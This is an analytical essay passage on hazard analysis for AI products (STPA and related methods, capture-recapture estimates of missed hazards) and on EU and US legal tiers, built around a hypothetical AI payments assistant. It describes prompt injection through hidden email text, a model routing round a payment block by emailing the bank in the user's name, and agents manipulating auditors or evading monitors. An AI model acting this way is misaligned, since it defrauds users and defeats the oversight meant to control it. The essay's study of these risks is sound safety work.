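Older methods would uncover some of the same problems. With failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team would examine the mail reader, the model, the payment tool and the bank connection in turn. It would soon find that the bank connection can time out, but it would be less likely to find the scenario in which the assistant follows the provider's instructions exactly and pays a thief.

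In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts take each point in a process and ask what would happen if it departed from the design, for instance if there were too much flow or none. This resembles STPA's four questions, but HAZOP assumes that the design is right. With a fault tree, analysts start from one bad outcome, such as an emptied account, and work backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. If they know how often each event occurs, they can calculate the probability of the outcome, which STPA does not provide. Leveson and Thomas object that this calculation assumes random failures, but software and people do not fail at random. A payment tool with a faulty rule, for example, will make the same mistake every time the rule applies.

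Slides published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, sort the methods by what they cover. FMEA includes failures that endanger nobody. Fault trees, HAZOP and STPA cover dangerous failures, and the slides list STPA as also covering dangers that arise without any failure.

Carlucci and colleagues rejected the older methods for studying an AI coding agent that a developer uses internally. They argue that HAZOP assumes a well-defined process and no adversary, and that a fault tree needs an identifiable trigger, which a gradual loss of control may not have. These objections are weaker for the payments assistant, where an emptied account is a definite event. A team could reasonably use STPA to find the scenarios and a fault tree to estimate how likely the few with good data are.

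Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, analysts using STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, in less time and for less money. They developed STPA, though, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the comparisons without giving any figures. STPA can be expected to find more causes because it defines a cause more broadly, but the claim that it always takes less time and money needs better evidence than the handbook provides.

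### Evidence from Google and from AI systems

Google first used STPA in 2020. In a pilot that Mylius describes, two engineers worked part-time for five months and identified defects in Google's services. The analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if they had done it beforehand. This is encouraging, but that judgement was made in hindsight, and one of the two people who reported it, John Thomas, co-wrote the STPA handbook. The pilot also doesn't show how many of the defects two good engineers would have found in five months without STPA.

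The Google Maps case is better evidence in one respect, because the engineers found the flaw before it did any harm. Klein and colleagues estimate that the work took 26 engineer-hours, and that it would have taken months if the flaw had surfaced in production. According to Falzone, later analyses at Google found hundreds of scenarios with a wide range of consequences.

Google has also kept using the method. *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, an episode of Google's engineering podcast, describes efforts to make STPA more practical for commercial software. In March 2026, two Google staff taught a workshop with Thomas. The slides are in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026). Google is under no obligation to use STPA, so it presumably finds the method worth the time. But these cases mostly concern outages and wrong data, where engineers can readily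 agree on what should have happened. It is harder to agree on whether the user "would endorse" an email.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tested whether STPA works for AI. They applied it to three systems:

- a linear regression model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis
- a reinforcement learning system, under development in Canada, that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes without a human in the loop
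- text-to-image models that artists use to draw storyboards for videos

For the insulin system, Rismani met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image models, she interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15. The team found that STPA's main steps applied to all three systems but needed adapting, because the systems differed in opacity, autonomy and the complexity of their outputs. The team turned the adaptations into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

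Rismani and colleagues report that STPA helps analysts find hazards that arise when several separate problems accumulate, take account of social causes of harm, trace each harm to the people who could prevent it, and keep watching for new hazards after launch. The study shows that people can use STPA on quite different kinds of AI, but not that using it prevents more harm, because the researchers ran the analyses themselves and drew their conclusions by reflecting on the experience.

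Mylius later applied STPA to a hypothetical deployment inside an AI company and found technical, human, organisational and operational causes that a less structured analysis might miss. Mylius compared the results with a published safety argument that was not meant to be exhaustive, so it was bound to have gaps. Mylius also accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. The pilot that Mylius proposes would be a fairer test. One or two people at an AI company would apply STPA to a threat the company has already studied, then record any new findings, how serious they are and how long the work took.

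### Duties with no named holder

Engineers can analyse the organisation around a model the same way they analyse its software. Carlucci and colleagues studied a generic AI developer, reconstructed from companies' published policies, other public documents and law. They used STPA and two related methods. In the first related method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), analysts read a description of how a system is supposed to work and look for missing controllers, commands and feedback.

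With STECA, they found four duties that the public documents assigned to nobody in particular:

- keeping the rules on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI system's work
- reporting incidents

Carlucci and colleagues also found someone with the authority to expand a deployment temporarily before an audit, but no one named as able to shrink one. They acknowledge that the companies may well have assigned these duties internally, and other analysts might draw the control structure differently. Even so, a regulator can't check whether the right person acted if the public documents name no one. California law requires the risk assessments and quarterly summaries.

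The STPA analysis showed how a correct command could arrive too late. A safety team might shut down an AI agent only after it had done damage, because the warning was stuck in a queue or the team needed permission. The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), deals with safeguards that weaken through ordinary use. For example, if a company switches to a new model overnight, its monitoring may still be tuned to the old model's behavior.

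The payments assistant's provider could have all of these problems. It has a command to pause all payments, but the control structure does not specify who gives it at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 payments a minute across all its users, the first warning takes 30 minutes to reach a person, and that person needs another 30 minutes to get permission to pause payments. A faulty update could then send 60,000 payments before anyone stopped it. A sensible release condition would be that a named person is always on duty, has the authority to pause payments without asking anyone, and has done so within five minutes in an unannounced drill.

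## What a decision that starts from hazards misses

The hazard table for the payments assistant starts from four losses, all of them to the user. Suppose a fraudster uses the assistant to write to pensioners in the name of their bank. One constraint requires outgoing messages to be ones the user would endorse, and the fraudster would endorse these. The assistant could satisfy all six constraints while helping to defraud people who have never used it.

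### Losses that nobody listed

In STPA, a team identifies losses by asking the people with a stake in the system, so the list depends on whom the team asks. Mylius analysed an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and listed six losses. The company would bear all six, which include lost intellectual property, a damaged reputation and fines. Mylius notes that a full analysis might add losses to others, such as harm to national security.

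Carlucci and colleagues also took the developer's point of view when they listed six losses for an internal coding agent. They admit that this "appears to understate the stakes", because society would bear harms such as deaths. They left out society's losses because they thought mixing them with the developer's would make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements anyone could act on.

That is a sensible way to keep an analysis manageable, but the omission carries through every later stage, because each hazard must lead to a listed loss and each unsafe control action must lead to a listed hazard. If nobody lists the pensioners' savings, the team can answer all four questions about "send an email" and never consider fraud by the user. An afternoon with a bank's fraud department and a consumer group would probably be enough for the team to add "somebody other than the user loses money"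 to the assistant's list of losses.

A team that takes its hazards from earlier work can also miss whatever that work missed. In Mylius's example, the 18 hazards come from an existing threat model. STPA is good at finding new ways a listed hazard could arise, but a team that starts from somebody else's list is less likely to add hazards to it.

### Dangers that come with the model

Even with the pensioners included, an analysis of the assistant would not cover whether its model can help someone design a pathogen, because none of the losses involves an epidemic and nothing about mail or payments would lead the analysts to consider one.

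The developer sells access to the same model to many other companies. If 300 of them analysed their products with equal care, they would list hazards involving invoices, school timetables and insurance claims, and perhaps none would list pathogens. But someone who wanted help with a pathogen would need only one of the 300 products to provide it.

The gap widens if the model is stolen or openly released, because most of the assistant's protections are outside the model. The payment tool blocks unapproved accounts, the spending cap limits the damage, and a person on duty can pause everything. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it without these protections. The copy still has the model's abilities and its training to refuse some requests, but further training can weaken the refusals. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights, or how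 heavily to guard them, therefore learns more from capability tests than from any product's hazard list.

Products built on one model also share its flaws. If text hidden in an email makes the model obey a stranger in one product, the same text will probably work in many others that day. Each company might reasonably judge its own losses tolerable, but none would have added up the losses across all the products.

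If the developer tests for these dangers, a product company can fairly treat them as the developer's responsibility. But the company then depends on the developer's capability-first assessment, and it should find out what that assessment covered.

### Assumptions that a later model breaks

Every hazard analysis relies on assumptions about what people and machines will do. A wrong assumption can invalidate a careful analysis, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers assumed that pilots would quickly correct a certain fault. With AI, an assumption can also be right when the team makes it and become wrong later.

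In Mylius's example, a weaker AI model monitors the research agent, and the analysis treats the weaker model as incapable of scheming or deception. That assumption may no longer hold if the company later upgrades the monitor to keep pace with the agent. In one of the loss scenarios, the agent persuades a human auditor to pass suspicious work. The designers assumed that auditors would resist manipulation, an assumption that becomes riskier as models get more persuasive.

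The payments assistant could run into similar trouble. Suppose the developer retires the old model and replaces it with a more resourceful one. The payment tool blocks a transfer because the supplier has changed banks, so the new model emails the bank in the user's name and asks it to approve the new account. The payment tool is still working as the team intended, but a team that thought of email only as a way to leak secrets would not have listed it as a way to move money.

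One of the eight hazards that Carlucci and colleagues list is a mismatch between the safeguards and the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy. If that happens, the system has to detect it and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. But detecting it requires someone to test what the new model can do, which is the first step of a capability-first procedure.

New models can also arrive before a hazard analysis is finished. Google's pilot of STPA took two part-time engineers five months. In about the same time, between April and September 2026, OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then to Astra.

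The comparison is a little unfair to STPA, because the bank, the user and the payment tool stay the same when the model changes. Mylius argues that a diagram of the control structure makes it easier to see which commands a change affects. For each new model, the team would mostly have to recheck its assumptions, which might take days and is possible only if the team wrote them down.

### Attackers who look for the gaps

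If a team's list covers the causes of 95% of accidental wrong payments and the company fixes them all, only 5% of those accidents remain. But thieves can keep trying new tricks until one works, and then they will use it on every customer. A list that protects well against accidents may therefore protect very little against theft.

STPA prompts analysts to ask how somebody could forge or block each message, but some companion methods are less suited to analysing attackers. Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM to study how safeguards weaken in ordinary use, and they point out that it assumes people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. An AI agent that adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate that assumption.

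The attacker may also know what is on the list. For example, in the generic company that Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed from public sources, the coding agents can read the documentation and code of their own safeguards. A company can look for gaps in the list by hiring testers who haven't seen it to attack the product. Anything they find that isn't on the list is direct evidence of what the analysts missed.

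### How long to keep looking, and how much risk to accept

Carlucci and colleagues analysed a simple control structure with three controllers and seven control actions. They found 22 unsafe control actions and, with a language model's help, about 250 loss scenarios. That was too many to work with, so they reduced them to about 30 types. At the same number of scenarios per control action, the payments assistant's 25 control actions would lead to nearly 900 scenarios.

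They deliberately did not rank the results. Estimating severity and likelihood would require operational data that companies don't publish, and they thought guesses would give a false impression of precision. Researchers working from public documents can stop at an unranked list, but a company deciding whether to launch next week needs to know which of the 900 scenarios matter most and how much of the remaining risk it should accept.

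STPA doesn't answer the second question. The release requirement that no misdirected payments go through in 3,000 attempts depended on a judgement about the tolerable failure rate. A more cautious team could have required 30,000 attempts. Capability thresholds depend on judgement too, but developers usually set them before they see a model's results. A hazard-first team can get the same benefit by agreeing on a tolerable rate for each loss before testing starts. Otherwise it may keep adding minor hazards indefinitely or, more likely, stop at the launch date and treat the list as complete.

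### Using disagreement to estimate what is missing

Two competent teams will produce different hazard lists. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts using their sources would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for methods that rely on judgement, and say that the methods let others inspect the judgements but do not eliminate them.

The disagreement gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, called capture-recapture. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in a second catch carry marks.

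Suppose team A finds 40 hazards in the payments assistant, team B finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. Team A found two-thirds of B's hazards. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 40 hazards are two-thirds of the total:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, which leaves about 10 of the estimated 60 unseen. Chance alone makes this estimate imprecise, and the same counts would fit any total from 50 to about 70.

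The estimate also depends on what counts as the same hazard. A strict reader who accepts only 15 matches would estimate 80 hazards in total, 25 of them unseen, while a lenient reader who accepts 25 matches would estimate 48, with 3 unseen.

A more serious problem is that some hazards are harder to find than others, and both teams tend to miss the hard ones. The next table shows invented numbers for a product with 100 hazards, half easy to find and half hard. Within each half, the teams find hazards independently.

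| Hazards | Real number | Team A finds | Team B finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 35 | 28 | about 20 |
| Hard | 50 | 5 | 2 | almost none |
| All | 100 | 40 | 30 | about 20 |

The teams' counts are the same as before, so the formula again gives 60. But 50 hazards remain unseen, five times the estimated 10. Adding another 100 hazards that neither team could find would not change the estimate.

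The two published lists of losses show the same weakness. Mylius listed six losses, and so did Carlucci and colleagues. Four appear on both lists: intellectual property, reputation, money and legal trouble. The formula gives 6 × 6 ÷ 4 = 9, and the lists contain eight different losses, so only one seems to be missing. Yet neither list includes any loss to anyone outside the company. This is not a fair test, because the omission was deliberate and Carlucci and colleagues knew Mylius's work. But two teams with the same employer, or the same language model drafting their scenarios, could share a gap like this without noticing.

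Software engineers have used capture-recapture in inspections since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Several inspectors read the same document separately, and the overlap between the defects they find helps a manager decide whether to order another inspection.

The most relevant test is in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997). It compared the method's estimates with the known number of defects in documents inspected by software professionals at NASA. The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough. With four or more, versions that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others were typically off by 5% to 16%. *An Experimental Evaluation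 of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults, because software development doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions.

A two-team estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum. The company has good reason to keep looking if the estimate is 10 unseen hazards, but it learns little if the estimate is zero. Hazards are also probably harder to count than defects in a document, since analysts can split or merge them at will.

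### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

How often users will run into unseen hazards matters more than how many there are. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next session with an AI system will produce a kind of failure testers have not yet seen.

The method treats testing as a series of imaginary bets against the claim that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session is still above some limit, such as 10%. The stake grows after each session without a new kind of failure and shrinks after each session with one. Once it has grown twentyfold, the developer can stop testing with 95% confidence that the chance is below the limit. Unlike with an ordinary statistical test, the developer can check the result after every session without weakening this guarantee.

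Li and colleagues tried this on records of about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which they identified 538 kinds of failure. To show that the chance of a new kind was below 10%, they needed 3,045 sessions on average, and people would have to check each one for failures. When an AI judge did most of the checking, people had to check only 896 sessions, but the test needed 8,943 in all.

A 10% chance of a new failure in each session is a weak guarantee for a product that handles money. Many of these failures would be trivial, but the method gives a misspelt greeting the same weight as an emptied account. It also requires the test sessions to resemble real use, or to differ from it in a known way. That may be possible for ordinary customers, but nobody knows in advance what thieves will try.

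Testing is also much better at revealing common harms than rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A company can therefore expect testing to reveal common hazards that its analysts forgot, but it still depends on someone thinking of the rare, catastrophic ones.

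### Longer lists, and a search that starts from capabilities

A team can find more hazards by consulting other people's lists. Ziosi and colleagues describe a growing number of risk taxonomies, some specific to chatbots, mental health or deepfakes. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a large public database that collects risks from earlier publications. A team analysing the payments assistant could go through it in a day or two and would probably find fraud by users listed there.

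A long list can also look complete when it isn't. A team that has written down forged invoices might tick "fraud" and move on without considering the fraudulent user. The repository's categories come from risks that people have already described, so a hazard specific to one company's payment screen won't be there. If two teams work from the same repository, their lists will overlap more, which will lower the capture-recapture estimate of what they missed even if they have missed just as much.

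*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses the repository as one source of ideas within a more structured search. In probabilistic risk assessment, a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries, analysts trace the chains of events that could lead to an accident, then estimate the accident's likelihood and severity.

In the version for AI, assessors work through a taxonomy with four main branches: the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its affordances, and the parts of society it could affect. For each entry, they imagine that characteristic at the highest level plausible for the system, with everything else unchanged, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from the system doing something well, such as writing a convincing fraudulent email, or badly, such as paying a forged invoice.

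This procedure is still hazard-first, because the assessors list hazards before they assign a level of risk. But starting the search from capabilities would fill two of the gaps in the payments assistant's analysis. The taxonomy includes biological knowledge whatever the product is for, so the assessors would ask about pathogens. They would also imagine a higher level of each ability, which would prepare the company for a more resourceful replacement model.

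The assessors then break each scenario into steps and estimate the chance of each step, given the ones before it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that thieves will target the assistant with hidden instructions this year, a 30% chance that the model will follow them, and a 1% chance that the payment tool will then fail to block the transfer. The chance of a theft this year is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0015, or about 1 in 700. Because these estimates are rough, the assessors record only a broad band of likelihood and one of six levels of severity. A standard table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

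When assessors disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and revise their estimates, and the highest revised estimate becomes the result. This guards against complacency, but one pessimistic assessor could raise the result considerably.

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, and they describe the specific hazards in their taxonomy as examples that assessors must add to. They favour breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Assessors decide when they have examined each entry enough, and must record why. The company still has to decide which risk levels it will accept. Expert reviewers liked the approach, but the spreadsheet that guides assessors was only in early user testing, so it is too soon to know whether assessors using it find more hazards than a good STPA team would.

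### Replies on cost and priorities

Proponents of STPA deny that it costs too much. Mylius argues that the effort should be proportionate to the possible harm, and that defects are far more expensive to fix when a company finds them later. This is persuasive for the payments assistant, because a few weeks of analysis would cost much less than refunding thousands of customers.

Mylius also answers the objection that such a thorough method distracts people from the worst risks, by arguing that a team can limit the analysis to the losses that matter most. Mylius cites the Nimrod Review, an inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft in Afghanistan, to support keeping the work focused on action. If earlier threat modelling has identified especially dangerous hazards, Mylius would have the team concentrate on preventing those rather than try to cover every hazard.

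This makes STPA practical, but it sacrifices some coverage, which is a main reason to use a systematic method. Mylius's demonstration follows one loss out of six, one hazard out of 18, and four unsafe control actions. A team that concentrates on its existing worries may find new causes of them, but it is unlikely to discover other problems it should worry about.

A company that lacks the resources for the whole analysis could examine the worst hazards in full, then examine a random tenth of the remaining unsafe control actions. If the sample included another way to empty an account, the company would know that it had set its priorities badly and should examine the rest before launch.

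## Legal tiers by use, by training compute and by capability

Regulators have less time for each product than its developer does, so most AI laws sort systems into classes and reserve the strictest duties for a few of those classes. Legislators can sort systems by what people use them for, by how much computation went into training the model, or by what the model can do. The payments assistant is classified differently under each scheme, but none clearly requires anyone to ask how its users' money could reach the wrong person.

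### Use: the EU's banned and high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI. For example, companies may not sell a system that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and good safeguards don't exempt a company from them.

The next class down is "high-risk". A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, or because its maker intends it for a use listed in the Act's Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, and its listed uses include sorting job applications, marking exams and rating people's creditworthiness. The same model can therefore be part of a high-risk system in one product and not in another.

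A company that sells a high-risk system has to do something close to a hazard-first analysis. Article 9 of the Act requires it to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, from both intended use and predictable misuse. The company then chooses safeguards, tests the system against metrics it set beforehand, and judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. It has to keep doing this for as long as the system is in use. The Act also requires logs, technical documents and human oversight. This hazard analysis comes after the system has been classed as high-risk, and legislators have already done part of what an STPA team does when it lists losses, by naming the kinds of harm that count.

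A company can sometimes avoid these requirements. If its system is on the Annex III list but performs only a narrow procedural task, for instance, the company may conclude from its own short assessment that the system poses no significant risk and record its reasons. It then does not have to do the longer assessment. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies would use to meet them weren't ready. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

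The payments assistant probably falls outside the high-risk class, because paying bills for an account holder is not on the list. Its provider would mainly have to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. An added feature that rated users' creditworthiness for lenders would be high-risk, and the provider would have to analyse it, but the feature that can empty an account would not trigger the same duty. Other laws, such as those on payment services and data protection, would apply to that feature, but they don't require this kind of analysis of the AI system as a whole. The European Commission can add uses to the list, but only within the eight areas and only if they are at least as risky as those already listed.

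### Training compute: the EU, California and New York

Sorting by use works badly for a general-purpose model, which has no single use. For the models themselves, legislators have turned to training compute, which engineers often estimate with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 100 billion × 17 trillion operations, or roughly 10²⁵.

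The EU's legal test is whether a model's abilities match those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer that passes this threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that its model doesn't belong in the class. The Commission can also add a model trained with less compute, based on factors such as its test results and number of business users. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has no such adjustment. It defines a "frontier model" as one whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations.

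New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
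| Size of company | Any | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| In effect from | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

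Providers of models in the EU's class must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the models against theft. California's law focuses more on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies and how it reviews them before a release. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. The developer must follow its own framework, but the law sets no minimum safety standard for it.

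SB 53 requires an assessment of catastrophic risk but not an open search for hazards, because it defines the risk narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage or loss of property. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

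SB 53 doesn't apply to the assistant's provider, which didn't train the model. The model's developer has duties under the law, but misdirected payments would rarely amount to a catastrophic risk. If a faulty update made the assistant send 1,000 wrong payments a minute, averaging $1,000 each, it would have to run unchecked for almost 17 hours to lose $1 billion. Even then, lawyers could dispute whether a million separate payments are one incident, and whether a model that pays the wrong person by mistake has committed theft.

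### How California's law works in practice

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. The law has companies design their own risk management and publish evidence about it, which government bodies check and later laws can draw on. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

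More than a year after the law passed, much of the checking still has to be worked out. Singer and colleagues list basic choices California faces, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident information. They think the state also needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, though they regard the law as a critical first step. Several of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the incident reports.

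Weak checking matters because the law leaves so much to companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that legislation now draws on and refers to the companies' frameworks. It therefore grades each framework against 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. SB 53 contains no comparable scale. A developer can comply more easily with a vague framework than with a precise one, because outsiders can more easily show a breach of a precise promise.

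The state laws may not last in their present form. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that addresses both the safety of frontier models and whether federal law should override state law.

### Why legislators accept a rough proxy

Developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, better algorithms alone contribute a threefold gain. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. Soon after that, an equally capable model would fall below the EU's threshold, which is a tenth of California's. Legislators could lower the thresholds to keep up, but they would then also cover many older and weaker designs.

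Training compute also leaves out improvements made after training, such as when a user gives a model more time to work on a problem or connects it to better tools. It can overstate ability too, since a developer that trains a large model badly may get a mediocre one.

Legislators use compute anyway because a developer knows the figure early, often before training starts, while a test score requires a model to test. A regulator can also check the figure against records of chips and electricity. Training on this scale is expensive, so universities and most start-ups fall below the threshold and don't need a separate exemption.

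Legal tiers based on capability need tests that regulators don't yet have. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, examines a proposal for federal oversight and finds that its most important requirements, including outside audits and tests for severe risks, rely on methods "that do not yet exist". It predicts that creating them will take several years. In its June 2026 proposal, Anthropic recommends that the law cover models whose capabilities could pose catastrophic risks, but it adds thresholds for revenue and spending, based on what it thinks training a dangerous model would require.

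Training compute is much easier to defend as a way of choosing which models to examine than as a measure of whether a model is safe. If a harmless model passes the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, its developer does some unnecessary testing. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more serious, because nobody has to test it unless, in the EU, the Commission notices it and adds it to the same class as models above the threshold.

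### Capability: the EU Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers models in the systemic-risk class, where compute has usually placed them already. A developer that follows the chapter goes through these steps:

1. **Identify the risks.** The developer lists ways in which the model could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and decides which of them are systemic. It considers the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances, and what people have learned from similar models. Whatever else it finds, it has to include four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.
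2. **Write scenarios.** For each systemic risk, it describes how the harm could come about.
3. **Analyse the risks.** It tests the model, gathers other evidence, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is.
4. **Compare the model with risk tiers.** The developer defines measurable tiers for each risk in its written framework. They have to refer to capabilities, and may also refer to propensities or to estimates of the risk itself. At least one tier has to be higher than any the model has reached.
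5. **Decide whether to accept the risks.** It allows a safety margin, considers its safeguards, and goes ahead only if each risk, and all of them together, are acceptable.

Under the Code, a developer has to search for hazards if its model's training compute is above a threshold, and the results of the search determine which capability tiers it needs. This protects against one fault of a fixed list, because a developer that identifies a systemic risk beyond the four listed has to deal with it, although how far it looks for one is largely up to the developer.

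METR (2025) published a sample framework, based mainly on this chapter, that companies can copy and fill in. The sample covers identification before tiers, as the Code does. METR warns that it doesn't believe the sample would reduce risks to acceptable levels, so a company that filled in every section could still have an unsafe model.

How the Code applies to the payments assistant depends largely on the word "systemic". An earlier version of METR's sample describes systemic risks as those that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm. A careful model developer might include the risk that its model will obey instructions hidden in emails, because the same trick could work in hundreds of products at once. The developer would have no reason to examine one company's approval screen, and the Code places no duty on that company.

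### How OpenAI fits its thresholds to the law

OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework in May and said the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document shows how the company applies that approach to the Californian law and the EU Code.

For weapons and cyberattacks, OpenAI mostly gives its existing thresholds new names. Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the definitions of High and Critical, and tier 1 covers weaker models. Astra would be in tier 3 for cyberattacks. The Code allows this reuse, but it means that thresholds written before the legal duty now help OpenAI meet it.

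OpenAI also describes tiers for loss of control. A tier 2 model does the work of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection under many kinds of testing. A tier 3 model surpasses the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out its evasion of human control. These tiers are hard to measure because a tier 3 model would be good at hiding that it belonged in that tier. OpenAI calls them exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement. Nuclear weapons present a different difficulty, since OpenAI says nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting.

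OpenAI's list of systemic risks contains only the four that the Code makes compulsory. The company doesn't publish the risks it considered and rejected, so outsiders can't tell whether it searched widely and found no others. The framework also has no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code calls for tiers for all four compulsory risks. The published document is a summary for EU purposes, and the full version may include them.

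OpenAI's example of a severe harm is also slightly narrower than the definition in California's law, because it counts only deaths, while the law counts serious injuries too. An attack that blinded 60 people and killed nobody would meet the law's casualty test but wouldn't match OpenAI's example, although OpenAI presents its figure as an illustration, not a limit.

When OpenAI accepts the residual risk of a model, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate them. This addresses a weakness of hazard analyses, which can rely on unwritten assumptions. OpenAI says it will update its report on a model if, for example, new uses or new connections to OpenAI's own systems materially increase the risk. A customer that connects the model to a bank account would have to do its own analysis.

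OpenAI decides every six months whether such an update is due for its most capable models. It can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. That saves work on a model that is about to be replaced, but customers may keep using the old model long after the new one is released.

### The proposal for government hazard levels

Under all these rules, the developer writes the capability tiers and decides which one its model is in. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wants the US government to write the tiers instead. His plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which he announced on 17 November 2026, is a short policy document and not a bill.

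Kelly proposes a common scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels together. They would base them on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

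In Kelly's plan, "hazard" means roughly how dangerous a model is, so the levels classify models primarily by capability, despite their name. The document doesn't include criteria for each level. Setting them is the hardest part, and six months is very little time if the Institute for Security and Technology is right that the necessary tests will take years to develop. The agencies might meet the deadline by relying on compute or by adopting the thresholds that companies already use.

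The plan's other main element, which could matter more, would place federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to models and facilities, and would check safeguards while the models were still in development. Kelly compares them to the officials who supervise large banks and nuclear power plants. Such examiners could have asked OpenAI why it wasn't monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill drafted in the US House of Representatives, would instead have licensed outside organisations assess whether the largest developers' frameworks and safeguards are adequate. Anthropic also recommends outside assessment for the industry.

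The work of Kelly's examiners would be limited to national security and would exclude business decisions, so they would check whether thieves could steal the payments assistant's model, but not whether the assistant could pay a forged invoice. The plan would require documented risk assessments and independent tests before AI is deployed in high-risk military and intelligence work, but would not require them of a company selling the assistant to the public.

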